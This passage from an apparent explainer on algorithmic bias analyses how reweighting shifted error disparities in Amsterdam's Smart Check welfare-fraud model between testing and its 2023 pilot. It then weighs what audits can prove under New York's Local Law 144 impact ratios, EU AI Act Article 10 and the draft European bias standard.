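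| Western, not worth it | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not worth it | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |

Before weighting, 45% of Western and 60% of non-Western records were labelled suspicious. After weighting, the figure was 51% for both, so the model learned from records in which the two groups looked equally risky.

Reweighting thus pushes a model towards equal flag rates, even if the team only wanted to equalise errors. Ionescu and colleagues tested this on simulated patients with accurate labels. In one set of simulations, 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority had the condition. Reweighting raised the model's miss rate for the minority by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 people in that group. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from serving the minority worse. Overall accuracy hardly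 changed, so a team that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the harm.

In medicine the harm is a missed illness, but in welfare screening it is a needless investigation. The same adjustment therefore hurts the group with the lower recorded rate, because the model flags more of its members. Amsterdam didn't know whether its labels exaggerated errors by non-Western applicants. If they did, reweighting partly corrected an injustice. If the labels were accurate, it moved needless investigations onto Western applicants.

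In testing, the correction worked as intended. Non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged, and afterwards the two groups' false positive shares were almost equal. In an internal test, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

However, the groups moved further apart on the false discovery rate, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants widened. When the groups' true rates differ, their error rates can't all match unless the model is perfect. But improving a poor model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed in these cases.

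### The skew reverses

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August, while the city's entry in a public list of government software, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, dates it to April to July. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, not fewer, and was hardly better at picking applications that deserved investigation. The groups it wrongly flagged had also changed:

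| Who chose the applications | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Some of this disparity could be due to chance. Suppose half of the pilot's applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women. The margin of error would be about 3.6 points, more than the 3.3-point difference. If the shares were 30% and 36.6%, the margin would be about 4.6 points, less than the 6.6-point difference, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

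If the difference was real, the weights alone can't explain why it reversed for sex. The city put no weights on sex, and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often in testing. Something else must have changed between the test and the pilot, and at least three changes are possible.

The 2023 applicants may have differed from the people the correction was tuned on, which can make a correction overshoot. Suppose the uncorrected model wrongly flags non-Dutch applicants at a rate 4 percentage points higher than Dutch applicants, and the weights remove that gap. If the gap would have been only 1 point among the 2023 applicants, the same weights would cause the model to wrongly flag Dutch applicants at a rate 3 points higher than non-Dutch applicants.

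The reviewers may have judged differently. The pilot wrongly flagged the same groups as caseworkers did. If staff cleared Dutch applicants and women more readily than others, almost any way of choosing applications would seem to flag those two groups wrongly. The reference standard would then create part of the skew, as it did with the tumour outlines. But reviewers' judgements had produced the opposite pattern for the model in the earlier test, so this explanation holds only if the reviewing changed.

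The selected records may also have made the test misleading. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) proves that a model adjusted to be fair on records selected by a biased policy can remain unfair in the full population. In its example, based on police stop-and-frisk records, the adjusted model still harms the groups that the policy harmed. This would fit the return of the caseworkers' pattern in Amsterdam, but it wouldn't explain why the first model had the opposite pattern.

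### Assigning the faults

The excess flags are the easiest fault to assign. Training-data skew contributed, because the training cases were far more suspicious than ordinary applications. But the city knew this and could have compensated with a higher threshold, so the threshold was a developer choice that also contributed. Lighthouse Reports also thinks it was too low. The city already has the scores, so it could test this by recalculating the results at higher thresholds. A higher threshold would reduce flags, but wouldn't necessarily make the model better than caseworkers at telling good applications from bad ones.

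The city's choice of correction probably caused the wider gap for parents, since the gap appeared when the city reweighted the records. The city said it hadn't checked for differences between applicants with and without children.

The first model's skew against non-Dutch applicants is much harder to assign to a source. Reweighting removed the skew, but that doesn't show that the data caused it. Reweighting forced the groups to look equally risky without adding people to the records or correcting any labels. That would narrow the gap whether the cause was a prejudiced label, a proxy among the 15 features or a real difference in how often people made mistakes.

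The caseworkers' results are also inconclusive. Under the old process, non-Dutch applicants seemed less likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly investigated. This could be because the caseworkers weren't prejudiced against them, or because staff too readily declared investigations of non-Dutch people justified.

To find out, the city could have experts relabel a sample of old files, with names and nationalities hidden. It could then train four versions of the model, one for each combination of old or corrected labels and investigated or randomly chosen applications, and test them on another random sample. Removing features one at a time would show whether any acted as a proxy. The city could again keep the reviews from affecting applicants.

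Explaining the reversal requires different comparisons. The city has two models, the original and the reweighted one, and two sets of applications, from 2021–22 and 2023. Running the original model on the 2023 applications would be especially informative. If it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, the applicants or the reviewers had probably changed. If it still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, the reweighting had overcorrected. The city would also need to review some applications that the pilot model passed, because the original model might have flagged them.

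*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for a finer division. The method divides a drop in performance from one setting to another among separate changes, such as a different mix of applicants or a different relationship between features and labels. Like the four-version procedure, it averages over every order of the changes. It reweights existing cases to imitate each combination of changes, so it doesn't require retraining, but it does need individual records from both settings and knowledge of which variables influence which. In one of the paper's examples, two different causes produce exactly the same rise in error, so it's impossible to tell from the error alone which one occurred.

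European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from releasing individual records, but such work may still be possible. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how journalists sent their code to the city, which ran it on the real data and returned totals for each group. A harder problem is that the city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, so a rebuilt version of the original model might differ from the one the city tested.

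None of these comparisons would reveal a cultural assumption in what counted as "investigation worthy". A person with several past addresses might be hiding something or might have been unable to find a permanent home. The city could judge the same files again by a narrower standard, such as whether the person would have received the wrong amount of money, and see whether the gaps between groups changed. Until someone does this, no one can say how much of the skew was cultural.

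### Was the city right to try?

The city can argue that it did what critics of such systems usually ask for. It measured its caseworkers' bias as well as the model's, tested the model without consequences for applicants, and opened it to journalists. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee had to confirm each flag, another investigated and a third made the decision. The city projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but the city stopped the pilot in November 2023 after bad results.

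Critics had objected long before that. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, told the city in March 2022 that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights. It also called the model disproportionate, because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by migration background could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, in ways that would be hard to detect. He also asked why the city didn't build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

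The correction made the gap for parents worse, which supports de Zwart's warning about side effects. The evidence doesn't show that every such model must fail, because the excess flags had a likely and fairly simple cause. The council opposed any use of such a system to judge welfare applicants, so even a perfectly even-handed model would not have answered its objection.

The caseworkers' bias remained after the city stopped the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to a process with similar problems. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025. The Algorithm Register's entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost every sensitive characteristic and is better at choosing what to investigate.

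## Judging a bias audit

Smart Check looks like a success in Amsterdam's register entry and a failure in the journalists' account of the pilot. Most readers of an audit can't rerun it to settle such a conflict, but they can work out what the audit proves by asking what the auditors had access to and what they changed.

### What each level of access can prove

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what an auditor can see. An auditor with *black-box* access chooses inputs and studies the outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's internal workings, including the numbers it learned in training. Training data, source code and documentation count separately, as *outside-the-box* access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) instead includes source code in white-box access, but usually not training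 data. Because definitions differ, readers who see that auditors had "white-box access" should look for a list of what the auditors received.

The table shows what each kind of access contributes to a diagnosis. An auditor can have one kind without the others.

| Access | Training-data skew | Developer choice | Cultural assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Can't confirm it or rule it out | Can test the threshold if the outputs are scores; can't test the target | Can reveal a default in a model's advice, but not its origin |
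| The model | Can't confirm it or rule it out | Can also show which features affect the scores | Can show whether a disputed category affects the scores |
| Training data | Can confirm that people are missing, and that labels are wrong if experts relabel a sample | Can show what else the developers could have predicted | Can show which categories the records use or leave out |
| Code and design records | Can confirm it or rule it out by rebuilding the system, but only with the training data | Can confirm it or rule it out in the same way | Can show who chose a category and why |
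| Real outcomes | Can test the labels of people whose outcome is known | Can confirm or rule out a badly chosen target | Can't detect an assumption built into the outcome itself |

To confirm that a system reflects a cultural assumption, an auditor needs a second standard, written by people who would define the matter differently. Technical access alone, however extensive, is not enough.

A missing piece can limit an otherwise thorough audit, as when the reporters in Rotterdam couldn't compare error rates because they lacked the labels.

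### New York's selection-rate ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the main statistic, which auditors calculate by race and sex:

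$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful disparity, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

Two tools can have the same ratio for different reasons. Suppose two companies each have 500 male and 500 female applicants, and 200 of each sex are suitable. One company's tool was trained on data from very few women and barely distinguishes suitable women from unsuitable ones. The other company's tool is as accurate for women as for men, but its developers added a rule that rejects anyone with a career gap, which excludes 30% of the women and none of the men.

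| | Men, either tool | Women, tool with few records | Women, tool with career-gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants selected | 180 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 126 of 200 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 20 of 300 | 50 of 300 | 14 of 300 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 28% | 28% |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Collecting more records on women would help the company whose tool has too few, and dropping the career-gap rule would help the other company. The ratio doesn't show which repair a company needs. Data on real outcomes would help, because 36% of the women selected by the tool with too few records are unsuitable, compared with 10% for the tool with the career-gap rule. A tool that made no mistakes could also have a ratio of 0.7, if 200 men and only 140 women were suitable.

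### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. But several problems make even the ratios of 0.8 or higher hard to trust.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.8, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, depending on how many of the 50 were selected, and the ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants they had left out. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups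 as the rest, the figure was 28%.

Under the law, audits of tools that score applicants count how many people in each group score above the median, although an employer may interview only the top few. In the earlier bell-curve example, the ratio between the two groups would be a perfect 1 at the median, but about 0.14 if an employer interviewed only people who scored above 0.7.

Some audits provide almost no information about the tool. The law lets auditors use invented test data when there are too few real applicants, and in at least one audit the scores came from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the ratio will be close to 1 however biased the tool is. The law also lets auditors pool results from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants.

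Enforcement has been weak. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and as of June 2025 they knew of no enforcement action by the city. Employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) is named after this problem. Wright and colleagues also avoid the term "bias audit" because the law covers only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender.

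In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and found that its reviews of employers' compliance were inaccurate. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a firm that carries out bias audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city did little to look for violations itself. They also report that the city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

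### Are simple outcome audits worth having?

An audit of selection rates is cheap because it needs only counts of who applied and who was selected. The company doesn't have to reveal how its software works, and regulators can apply the same formula to any tool. Cen and Alur argue that laws should guarantee auditors at least black-box access, which gives them concrete evidence about the system. Black-box testing also suits software better than human recruiters, since an auditor can run as many test cases as she likes on a program.

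Such evidence can have legal consequences. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the campaign group Global Witness found a large gender gap in who saw job adverts on Facebook. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm delivered these adverts in a discriminatory way, and France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October.

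The main argument against relying on outcome audits is that a company can improve its ratio without fixing its tool. The company whose tool has few records on women could raise its ratio from 0.7 to 0.8 by selecting 20 of the rejected women at random. Only about six of them would be suitable, and the tool would judge women as badly as before. Ratios are also less comparable in practice than in theory, because auditors disagree about which group to use for comparison. Under the law's definition no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one that did, generally for this reason.

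Companies can let auditors run any test on a model without letting them copy it. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto white-box* access, and it weakens the argument about trade secrets. The journalists in Amsterdam used a similar arrangement when they sent their code to the city.

A low ratio based on many applicants is good evidence of a disparity, but a high ratio is poor evidence that a tool is fair. Regulators could therefore use simple audits to decide which tools to examine more closely. They should also examine a random sample of tools with high ratios, or companies will learn that a high ratio is all they need.

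### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates how *providers*, the organisations that develop AI systems or have them developed, build and test high-risk systems. It has no equivalent of the impact ratio. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered.

Article 10 deals with the data that providers use to train and test these systems. Under the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers have to consider:

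- where the data came from, and how people labelled and cleaned them;
- the relevant design choices, and any assumptions about what the data measure;
- biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs;
- gaps in the data and how to fill them.

The data must also be representative enough for the system's purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. If a system doesn't learn from data, these rules apply only to the data used to test it.

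Article 10 covers training-data skew thoroughly and also covers some developer choices. For example, it would have required the maker of the health-cost tool to examine its assumption that cost measures illness. But it doesn't require providers to rebuild a system with a different target and compare the results.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to manage risks and to test systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. Article 11 covers technical documentation, and Article 15 covers accuracy. Article 13 requires instructions for users, but these must include the system's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". Article 14 covers human oversight, including the risk that people rely too much on the system. Article 27 requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects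 on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announces a draft questionnaire for this assessment.

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets these dates for Article 10 and the other requirements for high-risk systems:

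| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply |

A hiring tool already on the market in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 10 as long as its design stays much the same.

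The amendments also moved the rules on using sensitive data to check for bias into a new Article 4a. Providers, and now also organisations that use AI systems, may use data such as ethnic origin when other data would not be enough. They may not give other parties access to the data, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. An outside auditor may therefore have to send her code to the provider to run, and a later auditor may be unable to repeat the original test after the data are deleted.

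### The draft standard on bias

The Act leaves many practical details to technical standards, which providers can follow to show that they comply. The draft European standard on bias is prEN 18283. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, as well as bias from algorithm design choices, according to the German standards body DIN's page on the draft, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). This is broader than Article 10, and because it includes data used to assess a system, it should also cover faults in the reference standard. A companion draft, prEN 18284, covers ways to measure the quality of datasets, including how representative they are, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

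The draft opened for public comment in October 2026 and was still unfinished in early December. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for it, had already adopted ISO/IEC's report on bias as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023). They wanted the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026, and decided to skip the final vote on any draft that gets a positive result in public consultation. They will deal with comments on such a draft in the next version, so even a well-founded objection might not change the first edition.

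A negative result wouldn't necessarily cause a long delay. The draft on quality management did not get enough support in a consultation that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. By 14 October it had become the first AI Act standard cited in the EU's Official Journal.

### Do these rules reach cultural assumptions?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits to report an impact ratio, which compares the share of each group that a hiring tool selects. The law doesn't require the audit to examine how the employer defines a good candidate.

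Article 10 comes closer, because it requires providers to take account of the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting where people will use the system. A provider that sold a depression tool outside the West, for example, would have to consider whether Western questionnaires suit the patients there. But this does little about assumptions already present in the setting. In the earlier housemate example, the agency's data fit its own rules perfectly, and the disagreement was between the agency and some of the people it served.

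The draft standard may exclude such cases. ETUC describes the standard's subject as bias that the provider or the organisation using the system did not intend, judged by their own specifications. If the agency's specification counts a visiting relative as a housemate, the resulting flags are intended. The same reading could exclude the health-cost tool, because its developers meant to predict cost. DIN says more loosely that the draft "includes" unwanted bias, so the final text may cover more.

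Who writes the standard therefore matters. *Standardised bias?*, an article on standards bodies in the AI Act, argues that lawmakers left these bodies to settle difficult questions of value. They arguably lack the legitimacy to answer these questions alone, and may be unable to get groups with opposing interests to agree. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request on 27 November for more openness in how the standards bodies work. Napolitano worries that companies will keep considerable power to decide what counts as fair.

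### Signs of a weak audit

A reader should look past the verdict on an audit's front page. Gerchick and colleagues describe an audit that used only test data and marked every result green. Another auditor graded tools as having "passed" although most applicants' race or sex was missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. These signs are more informative:

- The audit reports only one measure. Amsterdam's reweighted model looked almost even by the measure the city chose, while the gap on another measure grew. A reader should ask for the number of people in each of the four boxes, from which she can calculate the other rates herself.
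- It makes claims about accuracy or errors without naming the reference standard, which may share the mistakes in the training labels.
- It merges groups, which can hide a disparity, or leaves them out. Local Law 144 lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so ratios for Native Hawaiians and American Indians are often missing.
- It names a cause, but nobody rebuilt the system. "The training data were unrepresentative" is only a hypothesis until somebody changes the data and measures the disparity again. An audit that reports a disparity without explaining it doesn't need a rebuild.
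- Nobody tested the system after launch. In Amsterdam, the groups that the model wrongly flagged more often changed between the test and the pilot. Even a yearly audit may not help if it reuses old data. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of the follow-ups appeared to cover the same period as the original.
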